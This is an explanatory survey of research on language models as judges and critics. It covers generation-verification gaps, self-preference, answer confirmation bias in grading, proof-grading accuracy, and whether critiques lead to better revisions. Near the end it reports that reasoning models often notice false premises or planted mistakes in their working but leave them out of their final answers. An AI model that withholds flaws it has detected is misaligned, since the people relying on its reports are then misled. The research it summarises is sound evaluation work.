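If a model could reliably pick out its own right answers, it could train on them and improve without outside help. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied this possibility with a formal version of the generation-verification gap. They write J(f) for the average score of a solver f, and f[w(û_g)] for the same solver after a judge g has filtered or reweighted its answers. The gap is then

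gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

Here û_g is the judge's score for an answer, and w turns that score into a weight. If the judge only accepts or rejects answers, w is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. Song and colleagues calculate the filtered score for each question and average the results, which avoids the exaggeration that comes from pooling the questions.

In the paper's example, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, and a model gives five answers for her total pay. Three of them are correct, at $10, so the solver scores 60%. The judge accepts two of the correct answers, rejects the third, and accepts a wrong answer of $8 that includes an invented bonus. Two of the three accepted answers are correct, or 66.7%, so the gap between that and the solver's score is 6.7 percentage points.

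Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible. In the babysitting example, the solver was 40 points short of a perfect score, so the relative gap is 6.7/40, or about 17%. This makes comparisons between strong and weak solvers fairer, because a rise of 2 points removes a twentieth of the errors of a solver that scores 60% but a fifth of the errors of one that scores 90%.

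They measured both gaps in models that had only been through pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. When the models judged their own answers by reasoning in writing and giving a score out of ten, the relative gap rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the computation used in pre-training, on both school and competition mathematics. The absolute gap showed no such trend. The smallest models, including some that solved a fair number of problems, gained nothing from judging themselves.

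The next table gives the absolute gap, in percentage points, when one size of Alibaba's Qwen2 model solves school mathematics problems and another size judges the answers.

| Solver | 0.5B judge | 1.5B judge | 7B judge | 72B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

Larger judges helped every solver more. Each judge generally helped larger solvers less, because those solvers made fewer errors and their errors were harder to find. When a model judged its own answers, the gap was 0.6, 2.8, 2.0 and 2.3 points, from the smallest model to the largest. The largest model judged the smallest model's answers very well but improved its own only a little.

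Lu and colleagues extended the comparison to 37 models from seven families and nine benchmarks. They separated three cases: models judging their own answers, answers from the same family, and answers from other families. To relate solving to judging, they used the 21 models that had been through post-training, which turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Better solvers judged more accurately in all three cases, but they also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers when judging their own work or their family's. Verifier gains were smallest when models judged themselves, and better solvers gained no more from self-judging than worse ones. Gains were a little larger within families and largest across them.

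This appears to contradict Song and colleagues, partly because the measurements differ. Song and colleagues found that the relative gap grew, while verifier gain is an absolute measure. The models also differed. Lu and colleagues found some benefit from self-checking in the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, but the benefit was close to zero in Qwen3 and in a group of models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek R1.

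They suggest that the newer models already check their work while solving, so a second check finds little. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", which appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The explanation is plausible, but writing such phrases doesn't prove that a model is checking its work. A direct test would be to stop a model from checking as it solves and measure whether a separate check then becomes useful.

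### Do models favour answers like their own?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output. Song and colleagues found that every model they tested gave its own answers 10 out of 10 more often than any other score. This alone does not show self-preference, because a lenient judge would do the same for anybody's answers.

For better evidence, Lu and colleagues measured how similar two models' solutions were. They compared 12 models in pairs, using a program that converts texts with similar content into similar lists of numbers. A judge accepted more of a solver's wrong answers when the solver's work was more like the judge's own. For models from different families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose. Gains within families were too small to show a clear pattern.

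The solvers in these comparisons differ in strength. A strong model that checks its own answers is judging a strong solver, which makes errors that are hard to spot and has little room to improve. Many of the solvers from other families are weak. Some of the apparent advantage of judging across families must come from this difference rather than from a preference for familiar reasoning.

A second analysis by Lu and colleagues partly addresses the problem. It measured similarity by the probability the judge assigned to the solver's text, then subtracted each solver's average, which in effect compares different judges of the same solver. Judges still accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose text they found more predictable, and gains across families were still lower. So similarity probably matters, but these results don't show how much of the difference between self-checking and outside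 checking it explains. The families also overlap, because the DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models trained on DeepSeek R1's output.

In the same study, Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after post-training that included reinforcement learning on reasoning. Both families got better at solving problems, Qwen3 far more than Qwen2.5. The trained models also became better judges of other families' answers, but they gained less from judging their own and accepted more of their own errors. This is some evidence that learning to solve problems makes a model a better judge of other families' answers. However, post-training also teaches models to follow instructions and answer in the required format, which could improve their judging even if their solving didn't improve.

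Jain's *The Self-Verification Cliff* tested self-checking in more recent models on 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each model produced eight answers to each problem and then chose one. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 54.7% of the problems but chose a right one on only 41.9%. By Jain's calculation, choosing among its own answers gave GPT-5.4-mini 36% of the improvement that a perfect judge would have given, and gave Google's Gemini-3.5-flash 43%.

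Jain also reports that the stronger of the two solvers lost more right answers in this way, and concludes that the shortfall grows with ability, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The effects of outside judges were very small. On 86 problems, a stronger judge from another family raised the score by 3.5 points (three more right answers) and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points (two fewer). These results still agree with those for Qwen2, where the smallest judge made the largest solver's answers worse.

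### Which tasks benefit from a judge

Lu and colleagues found the largest verifier gains on mathematics problems, Sudoku and 3-SAT, and smaller ones on science, social science and common-sense questions. They point out that Sudoku and 3-SAT solutions are quick to check, whereas judging a factual answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one. Complexity theory can't be the whole explanation, because the puzzles were so small. The 3-SAT problems had at most eight variables, which gives at most 256 combinations to try, and the Sudoku grids had only 12 empty cells.

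Even a quick check requires some skill. Song and colleagues gave models 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles. Qwen2's 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of them, and using its own judgments to filter its answers raised this to about 26%. The smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that these models had seen plenty of mathematics being checked in their training data but little Sudoku, and could not reason well enough to make up for it.

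No Qwen2 model gained as much as one percentage point on trivia questions from judging its own answers, although the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. Song and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that a model either learned a fact in training or did not. But Davidson and colleagues found that models can recognise facts they cannot recall. For example, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, but when it was shown scores, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones.

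Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute between Alice, who remembers the score correctly, and Bob, who does not. If the two ask the model about each claim in turn, it will accept only Alice's claim 70% of the time and only Bob's 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it will accept both claims or neither.

The two findings are compatible because the wrong answers came from the researchers in one study and from the models themselves in the other. Davidson and colleagues supplied false scores, which the model had no particular reason to rate as likely. Song and colleagues had each model judge its own mistakes, and a model's wrong answer to a trivia question is usually one it rates as likely. A model can therefore be useful for judging other people's factual claims even if it is poor at judging its own.

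### When judging is less accurate than solving

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (2026) compares how well language models solve and judge multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. The models were often less accurate at judging answers than at solving the same tasks. They accepted right answers more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and often missed a single small error in an otherwise correct solution.

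This result is surprising because, on a question with one right answer, a judge can solve the problem itself and compare answers. When its own answer is right, its verdict will be right too, and when its own answer is wrong, it may still reject a wrong answer by luck. A model that solves 80% of a set of questions could therefore judge at least 80% of the answers correctly. A model that judges a smaller share correctly than it solves is failing to use an ability it has. Qwen2.5-72B failed in this way when it accepted GPT-4o's solution to the problem about primes, and Sun and colleagues found that models solve questions less well when the prompt asks them for a verdict. A judge that works out its own answer before reading the solver's should avoid some of these errors. Comparing answers is harder in programming, where two correct programs can look quite different.

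Using a larger or newer model as the judge does not reliably improve judging either. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases from the Chinese developer MiniMax on four sets of human judgements. On a benchmark designed to mislead judges, accuracy rose from 46% to 62% between the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and reached 68% at 32 billion. On another benchmark, the largest model did slightly worse than the smallest. Among the steps between Qwen3 sizes and between MiniMax releases, only the one from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a statistically reliable improvement, and it did so on two of the four sets. These tests could have missed small improvements, and size and release date are only rough guides to solving ability, though developers often have to rely on them.

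The better judges in that study were also less swayed by irrelevant features of the answers. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the smallest Qwen3 model changed its preference 32% of the time, and the newest MiniMax model still did so 14.7% of the time.

### Judging with the right answer in hand

Judges may need solving ability mainly to produce an answer they can compare with the one they are judging. If so, giving them the right answer should make up for weak solving ability, and it largely did for the small model that Chandak and colleagues tested. Written marking criteria also help, according to *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, though they leave the judge with more to work out than the right answer does.

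Without such help, a judge's performance depends significantly on whether it could have answered the question itself, according to *No Free Labels*, a 2025 paper by Krumdick and others cited by Zhou and colleagues. But a judge can still help a model that is better at solving the problems. In the Qwen2 results, judges with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved the answers of the 72-billion-parameter solver, though only by about one percentage point. On hard mathematics problems that most attempts got wrong, the better judges reached about 65% balanced accuracy, which is well above guessing but too low for a judge to be used unsupervised.

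A reference answer lets a judge rely less on its own solving ability and more on that of whoever wrote the answer. Judges most need this help on the hardest problems, but there may be nobody who can write a reference answer for those.

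## Judging the reasoning when the answer is right

A judge that solves a problem itself and compares answers will approve any solution that reaches the right answer, however bad the argument. That may be good enough for marking a quiz, but not for a teacher who wants to know whether a child understands subtraction, or for anyone checking a proof.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested how well models judge reasoning when comparing final answers doesn't help. They started with sound solutions to 861 mathematics problems, ranging from grade-school word problems to competition questions. They then introduced flaws into the reasoning but kept the correct answers, producing 1,001 flawed solutions of four kinds.

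- For a missing premise, they removed a fact from the question, so that the solution relies on a number nobody supplied.
- For shuffled reasoning, they put the steps in random order.
- For missing reasoning, they deleted an essential step.
- For circular reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote solutions that assert the answer in learned-sounding language instead of deriving it.

Two control sets used the same 861 problems. One paired each problem with a sound solution, and the other paired it with a flawed solution that reached a wrong answer. A judge that only compares answers would do well on both controls but fail on the 1,001 flawed solutions that reached the right answer.

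The judges read a marking guide and six sample gradings, then graded each solution from 0 to 3, where 3 meant flawless. Any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw.

### How models and people graded the flawed solutions

All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the problems. They gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and marked down at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. They were less reliable at catching flawed solutions with right answers. OpenAI's o1 caught only 25.2% of these, GPT-5 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, 83.4%. The models caught most of the circular solutions, but many had trouble with shuffled steps, and all did poorly on missing steps.

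In one example, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the student must find the number of trucks. The circular solution gives the answer as 20, citing a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", and adds that 20, when doubled to represent the cars, completes the set of 60. GPT-6 Astra turned this remark into the equation t + 2t = 60, solved it to get t = 20 and credited the student with the reasoning. It gave full marks, though it called the invented principles unnecessary.

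Sun and colleagues count this as a failure because the student never wrote the equation. The grade is easier to defend than they suggest, since the student stated a condition and anyone can check that 20 satisfies it. But the solution doesn't show how the student found 20.

The researchers also recruited 195 adults in the United States, who each solved three problems and graded nine solutions. They solved 80.8% of their problems and caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions that reached the right answer, a difference of 6.3 percentage points. The difference was at least 11 points for Claude Fable 5 and about 70 points for o1.

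These figures probably overstate the difference between people and models. People judged only problems from the grade-school set, while the models also judged harder ones. People also withheld full marks from 16.9% of the sound solutions, compared with 9.5% for the strictest model, so some of their success with flawed work may come from grading more harshly in general. Even so, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught more flaws than people did. People were close to chance at noticing missing steps.

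### Does a right answer mislead the judge?

Sun and colleagues attribute the models' failures partly to what they call answer confirmation bias. In their account, the model solves the problem itself and approves the student's steps when the answers match, and it sometimes makes up a justification for a step that looks odd. They offer three kinds of evidence for this.

The first is the reasoning that models write before giving a grade. Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, sorted these texts by whether the judge had solved the problem on its own or followed the student's steps, and by how it had treated the flaw. Judges often solved the problem first. They often missed or excused the flaw when the answer was right, but the excuses largely disappeared when the answer was wrong. The sorting was rough. On 100 texts that people also labelled, Haiku's labels for the judge's method matched theirs 73%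 of the time, and labelling every text "followed the steps" would have matched 62% of the time. Written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to how a model reached its verdict, and the researchers had only summaries of that reasoning for some of the commercial models.

The second kind of evidence comes from linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one fact from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The researchers trained probes on four open models to tell valid from invalid reasoning. In OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B, the probe was right about 89% of the time on new examples of the kind it was trained on. It did worse than chance on flawed solutions that the model had wrongly judged valid. As the model wrote its evaluation of these solutions, the probe's estimate of the probability that the solution was valid rose from about 50% to over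 80%.

It is unclear what information in the activations the probe used. In the probe's training examples, the model had approved every sound solution and rejected every flawed one, so a probe that had only learned to predict the model's verdict would have scored just as well. Such a probe would necessarily fail on solutions that fooled the model. The researchers partly addressed this by training a second probe with such solutions included, but it still did little better than chance on them.

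However, their breakdown by type of flaw is hard to reconcile with that result. On shuffled solutions, a probe for GPT-oss-20B detected 84% of the flaws, while the model marked down only 23%, so the probe must have detected most of the shuffled solutions that the model approved. In these cases the model seems to have encoded the disorder without penalising it.

The third method, causal patching, tests whether the answer affects the verdict. The researchers took a flawed solution that a model had approved and raised its answer by one, say from 9 to 10. They recorded the model's activations at the changed answer, then inserted them while the model read the original solution, so that it processed the same flawed reasoning as if it led to a wrong answer. This reversed between 52% and 86% of the approvals, depending on the model.

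Patching shows that the answer influences the verdict, but a competent grader should reject a solution with a wrong answer. It would show that a right answer hides bad reasoning only if the patched model began to identify the flaws in the reasoning. It does not in one of the paper's examples, where the student simplifies an algebraic expression by citing invented axioms and the patched model rejects the work because a coefficient should be 21 instead of 22. A better test would be to ask the judge to name the first unjustified step and compare how often it succeeds when the answer is right and when it is wrong.

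### Would every good grader penalise these flaws?

Some of the flaws are debatable. In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the student has to find how far he rode between stops. The spoiled solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then gives the answer as 25 miles without showing the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek R1 identified the missing step but gave full marks on the assumption that the student had done it mentally. A teacher of young children might want to see 40 − 15 = 25, but most adults would leave it out of their own working.

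The shuffled solutions raise a similar question. In one problem, Jake watches a 52-hour show over five days, and the student works out Friday's 19 hours before showing where Monday's 12 came from. Every calculation is correct, and a reader can put the steps in order. GPT-5.4 remarked on the order but found no real logical flaw.

The instructions partly settle this, because one of the six sample gradings gave a shuffled solution only 1 point out of 3. GPT-5.4 therefore failed to apply the standard it had received. The marking guide also told judges to penalise logical leaps, but no sample solution lost marks for a missing step. One skipped its final subtraction, but the explanation for its score of 0 cited only its invented premises. Judges had to decide for themselves whether leaving out one subtraction counted as a leap.

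A missing premise is much harder to excuse, because without it the question has no answer. Three of the open models marked down between 63% and 73% of these solutions, and probes did little better, so the models seem to have missed the flaw in many cases. These results are the clearest evidence that good solvers overlook bad reasoning. The overall scores also reflect disagreements about how much a student must write down.

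### Judges trained to check every step

A process reward model is a judge trained to score each step of a solution instead of only the result. The ones that Sun and colleagues tested had similar trouble with answer confirmation bias. One with 7 billion parameters caught 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but 67.8% of those with right answers. It caught 91% of the circular solutions but only 49% of those with a missing step.

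The researchers suggest two causes, neither of which they tested. The first is that a step can look correct by itself when the problem is that something before it is missing. The second is the way developers label the training data. To avoid paying people to mark every step, developers often have a model continue the solution many times from each step and record how often it reaches the right answer. If eight of ten continuations succeed, the step scores 0.8. But a strong solver can recover from a bad step. It might fill in Henry's missing subtraction, or ignore the error and start again. The bad step would then get a good score, so a better solver could produce worse training data for a judge.

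Sun and colleagues also suspect that training models to reach right answers causes the bias in ordinary reasoning models, but they did not compare training methods. The newer models' better scores show that being good at mathematics does not inevitably lead to this weakness.

### Are people better at judging arguments than making them?

The paper's title alludes to *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), in which the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved mainly to persuade others and to avoid being misled by them. If so, we would expect people to be lazy about their own arguments, which others will test anyway, and more demanding about other people's.

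In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier, 2016), participants solved reasoning problems and justified their answers, then evaluated what they believed were other people's justifications. One was secretly their own. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to do so when their answer had been wrong. This is good evidence that people apply different standards to the same argument depending on whose they think it is.

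Mercier and Sperber also point to group discussion of the Wason selection task, in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. David Moshman and Molly Geil found in 1998 that 9% of students working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups. Someone in the group has to find the right argument, but the others can then recognise it.

The psychologist Jonathan Evans objected to Mercier and Sperber's theory on the grounds that people also reason alone, for example to think through future possibilities, and that this matters as much as argument. Earlier work by Evans with Julie Barston and Paul Pollard (1983) suggests that people are poor judges of arguments whose conclusions they already believe. Participants accepted about 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only about 10% of those with unbelievable ones. This is consistent with Mercier and Sperber's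 theory, which predicts that people will mainly scrutinise claims they doubt. But it means that the advantage in judging is weakest when the judge agrees with the conclusion, which is also when the models did badly.

The results from the 195 participants fit this more modest view. The participants were no better at grading than at solving, although grading took them less time, and they caught fewer flaws when the answer was right than when it was wrong. They may also have had less chance than the models to be misled by a right answer, because they could not solve about a fifth of the problems, and someone who doesn't know the answer has to rely on the argument. Comparing the stronger and weaker solvers among the participants could test this.

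### How well do good provers grade proofs?

Many proof problems state the conclusion in the question, so a judge has no final answer to compare. Computers can check proofs written in Lean, but most mathematical writing is in ordinary language.

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, tested how well models from 2025 write and grade proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Experts marked the models' own proofs from 0 to 7. In a separate test, models graded 1,000 proofs as correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect, without a reference solution. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The last column below gives the average distance between the model's grade and the expert's mark, as a percentage of the 7 points.

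| Model | Marks earned for its own proofs | Proofs put in the right category | Average grading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 65.7% | 50.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 37.6% | 52.5% | 20.5% |
| o3 | 20.5% | 54.0% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.6% | 44.3% | 30.2% |
| o4-mini | 11.4% | 47.3% | 25.2% |

Gemini Deep Think earned more than three times as many marks as o3 for writing proofs but graded only about as well. It had the smallest average error but chose the right category less often than o3. Five models are too few to measure a correlation, but the large differences in proof writing clearly did not carry over fully to grading. o3 also graded far better than chance on problems for which it could rarely write a good proof.

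How accurately a grader marks a proof depends on the proof's quality. In *REFGRADER*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade two sets of competition proofs written by models. Gemini separated complete proofs from incomplete ones well but gave weak and partial proofs too much credit, almost never awarding fewer than 3 points out of 7. On one set, its average error was 2.32 points, larger than the 1.87-point error that would have resulted from giving every proof the average mark.

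The researchers explain that fair partial credit requires knowing how far an unfinished approach is from working. A model that can solve the problem a different way may still be unable to judge that distance.

### What reference solutions and mark schemes change

Mahdavi and colleagues then gave the grader more help. Their procedure finds the reference solution most similar to the student's proof, breaks it into its main ideas, divides the 7 points among them, and grades the proof against the result. They measured agreement with human graders using quadratic weighted kappa, which is

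κ = 1 − D/E.

D is the average squared difference between the model's marks and the human marks, and E is the average expected if the model's marks were shuffled randomly among the proofs. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Because the differences are squared, a 4-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a 1-point disagreement.

On the first set of proofs, agreement was 0.36 without help, 0.42 with a similar reference solution, and 0.73 with the best version of the full procedure. On the second set, the figures were 0.43, 0.55 and 0.72. Most of the improvement therefore came from working out what each part of the proof was worth. Averaging the marks from several gradings did not consistently improve agreement for most versions, so the extra computation alone does not explain the improvement.

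Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, found that such help can also make grading worse. They made 48 proofs by putting errors into solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and experts graded them. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. The table shows how closely five models agreed with the experts, and how many points too many (+) or too few (−) they gave on average. Each mark is the most common of 16 attempts. "With help" means that the model had a reference solution and a mark scheme.

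| Model | Agreement without help | Agreement with help | Average excess without help | Average excess with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 0.49 | 0.65 | −1.08 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.62 | −0.56 | +0.98 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.33 | 0.45 | +1.58 | +1.38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.46 | 0.30 | −0.31 | +1.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.25 | 0.06 | +1.27 | +3.04 |

Help improved agreement for the first three models and reduced it for the two Qwen models, which graded much more generously with it. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that weaker graders award most of the points on each line of the mark scheme, whether or not the proof has earned them. With only 48 proofs, small differences in the table mean little, but the drop in agreement for the Qwen models is large.

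This limits the earlier finding that a very small model can grade final answers accurately when given the correct one. Comparing two final answers takes little skill, but comparing a long proof with a reference proof requires the grader to understand both, especially if they use different approaches.

Part of the difficulty lies in how the model grades. Ospanov and colleagues had the same models argue for each possible mark, rate those arguments and spend further attempts on the most promising. Combined with the mark scheme, this method raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.30 to 0.57, so these models could evidently grade better than they did at first.

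Training a model to grade also helped. After the researchers trained a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters on proofs containing deliberate errors, its agreement when given a mark scheme rose from 0.02 to 0.35. Some of the training data came from the same olympiad, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar problems.

### Why good averages can hide bad grades

An automatic grader can rank models accurately while misjudging many individual proofs. Luong and colleagues built a grader by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem. Its average marks for 14 models correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones. But without the reference solution and guidelines, Gemini 2.5 Pro put only 44.3% of individual proofs in the right category.

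The help explains some of the difference, and averaging explains some of the rest. If a grader's errors on single proofs are typically 2 points and unrelated, the error in an average over 30 proofs is about 2/√30, or 0.37 points. Correlation also ignores constant bias, so a grader that gave every model exactly 1 point too many would still have a correlation of 1.

An average can hide individual mistakes, such as two that this grader made. In one proof, a student knew that A was at least as large as both B and C, and concluded that B was at least as large as C. That does not follow, since A could be 10, B could be 3 and C could be 7. The grader accepted the step, but the expert gave the whole proof 0. In another proof, a student solved a geometry problem by an unexpected route but left out a condition in a key claim. The expert saw that the gap was easy to repair and gave 6 points out of 7,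 but the grader gave 0.

These two errors would largely cancel out in an average, but in training the first would reward a false argument and the second would discourage an original one. Luong and colleagues therefore recommend that people check individual grades. Experts also disagree, though usually only slightly. The two experts in the study by Ospanov and colleagues gave the same mark to 58% of proofs and were within one point of each other on 85%.

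## Criticism that leads to a repair, and whether it must be trained separately

A critique is feedback on what is wrong with a piece of work and where. People usually want one so that the next attempt will be better, which takes more than a correct verdict. A grader can be right to give a proof 2 points out of 7 and still be unable to say how to fix it.

*LEDGE* (2026) gives an example from AI systems that correct their own pictures. A critic without special training examined 2,212 generated images, of which 1,324 did not match their descriptions. It recommended changes to only 7% of the correct images, but it correctly identified both the error and the object in only 39% of the failed ones. When a picture had too few objects, the critic recommended removing objects 84 times and adding them only 33 times. In those 84 cases, it correctly judged that the picture was wrong, but its advice would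 have made the picture worse.

### Answering, judging and criticising compared

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to measure this difference. The OpenAI researchers trained five language models of increasing capability to summarise one aspect of a passage, say whether a summary had a flaw, and describe the flaw. In one example, the passage is about a quiet king who turns out to be Steve, a character in the video game Minecraft. The summary sets the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique says it should mention the video game.

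In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), labellers who saw eight of the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in a summary than labellers who worked alone. When someone had deliberately written a misleading summary, the model's help raised the share of labellers who found the planted flaw from 27% to 45%.

To compare the three abilities, the researchers had each model write two answers to the same question. The average quality of the answers measured how well the model answered. To measure judging, they had the model choose the answer it thought less likely to be flawed. To measure criticism, they had the model criticise both answers and a person rate how valid and serious each criticism was. The answer with the less serious flaw was then chosen. If a model could describe every flaw it could detect, choosing by its criticisms should have worked at least as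 well as letting it choose directly.

Critiques did worse than judgements on summaries, and the shortfall was about the same in large models as in small ones. They also did worse on 3-SAT, but better on adding six-digit numbers and on reading-comprehension questions. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate as critiques". A less worrying explanation they gave for the summary result is that a model might recognise the style of a labeller whose summaries often had flaws, and so be right about a summary without knowing what was wrong with it.

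Those models had learned only from examples that people wrote, and people rated their critiques. Later researchers trained critics by reinforcement learning and scored each critique by whether it led to a correct revision. The 2022 study had begun to test whether critiques led to better revisions. Its larger models could improve their summaries using their own critiques, but the smallest could not. But critiques helped more than simply asking for a better summary only when the model wrote several critiques and picked the best.

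Newer models still fail to report some of the flaws they detect. This is easier to see in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. *RPCBench* (2026) gave seven of them requests for recommendations that rested on false premises. In 27% of the roughly 24,600 cases where a model identified the false premise in its working, its final answer did not mention it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted mistakes in models' reasoning and found that the models sometimes still reached the right answer without ever stating that there had been a mistake, which is good enough for solving a problem but useless as criticism.

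### Scoring a critique by the next attempt

Suppose that a share p of a solver's answers are correct, and that the solver revises every answer after reading a critique. Let a be the chance that a correct answer stays correct, and b the chance that a wrong one becomes correct. The new share of correct answers is

pa + (1 − p)b.

Take 100 answers, 60 of them correct, and a critic whose advice leads to the repair of one wrong answer in five, so that b = 0.2. The solver repairs 8 of the 40 wrong answers. If a = 0.95, the solver also spoils 3 of the 60 correct ones, and the share of correct answers rises to 0.65. If a = 0.85, the solver spoils 9 and the share falls to 0.59. The second critic does harm even though its advice repairs just as many answers as the first critic's. (Verifier gain has no counterpart to this, because a judge can reject a correct answer but cannot turn it into a wrong one.)

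Critiques help on balance only if they fix more answers than they spoil, which means (1 − p)b must be greater than p(1 − a). This gets harder as the solver improves. If a solver is right 90% of the time and critiques fix 20% of its wrong answers (b = 0.2), they fix only 2 answers in 100. They do more harm than good if they also spoil more than 2 of the 90 correct answers.

Small differences in a have an even larger effect over several rounds. If a and b stayed constant, the share of correct answers would approach b/(1 − a + b), where repairs and losses balance. That is 80% for the first critic and 57% for the second. In practice b would probably fall, because the easiest errors get repaired first.

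Both rates also depend on who does the revising. *CCTU* (2026) gave models detailed feedback on their errors in using software tools. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors and OpenAI's o3 only 19%, so a critic's apparent skill could vary widely with the solver. Often, though, the solver mainly needs someone to find the flaw. In *RefineBench* (2025), a set of 1,000 problems from 11 fields, most models improved little over five rounds of revision without feedback, but a lot when told what to fix.

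### RealCritic

In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark on this idea because they distrusted an earlier one, CriticBench, which counted a critique as good if its verdict was right. Their human evaluators read a sample of critiques and found that about a third of those with correct verdicts were low quality.

In RealCritic, a model reads a question and a solution, writes a critique and then a corrected solution, and scores a point if the corrected answer is right. The questions come from five mathematics benchmarks and three sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly in science. In one test the model criticises its own solution. In the other it criticises solutions from other models, about half of which are right, so a critic that changed nothing would score about 50%. RealCritic makes this second test harder by taking wrong solutions from the strongest model that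 failed and right ones from the weakest that succeeded.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the eight sets.

| Model | Own first answers | Own answers after self-criticism | Others' solutions after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
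| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

Five of the six models made their own work worse. They repaired few of their wrong answers, usually under 5%, and changed more of their right answers to wrong ones. The best solver, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, declined the most. All six improved other models' solutions on average, but again their ranking did not match their ranking as solvers. Mistral Large solved fewer problems than either Qwen model but repaired more of other models' work.

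Results differed widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. When the models criticised others' solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, they ended with 85% to 94% correct. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, all six models ended below the 50% they started with, and one fell to 27%.

Tang and colleagues present o1-mini, an early reasoning model, as the exception that can improve its own work. This is only partly convincing, because its average gain comes entirely from two test sets, ARC and College Math, on which its first answers were strangely poor. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it first scored 68%, at least 18 points below every other model, and then 87.5%. Without those two sets, it would have lost about 3 points on average. But it gained 5 to 13 points on each of the other four mathematics sets, which none of the older models did.

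The design also has a weakness that the researchers acknowledge. The same model writes the critique and the correction, so it can ignore the solution it was given and solve the problem from scratch. They adjusted the instructions and checked the outputs to limit this, but a good score may still partly reflect skill at solving problems rather than at critiquing.

### Where more recent models stand

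Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, ran a similar test on two much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One model wrote a program for each of 116 medium and hard competition problems. A reviewer then read the problem and the program, without being able to run anything, and returned either the same program or a corrected one. The paper's counts of fixes and losses give a and b directly.

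| Writer | Reviewer | Correct programs that stayed correct (a) | Wrong programs fixed (b) | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 78 of 83 (94%) | 26 of 33 (79%) | 71.6% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 77 of 83 (93%) | 21 of 33 (64%) | 71.6% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 103 of 106 (97%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 91.4% | 91.4% |
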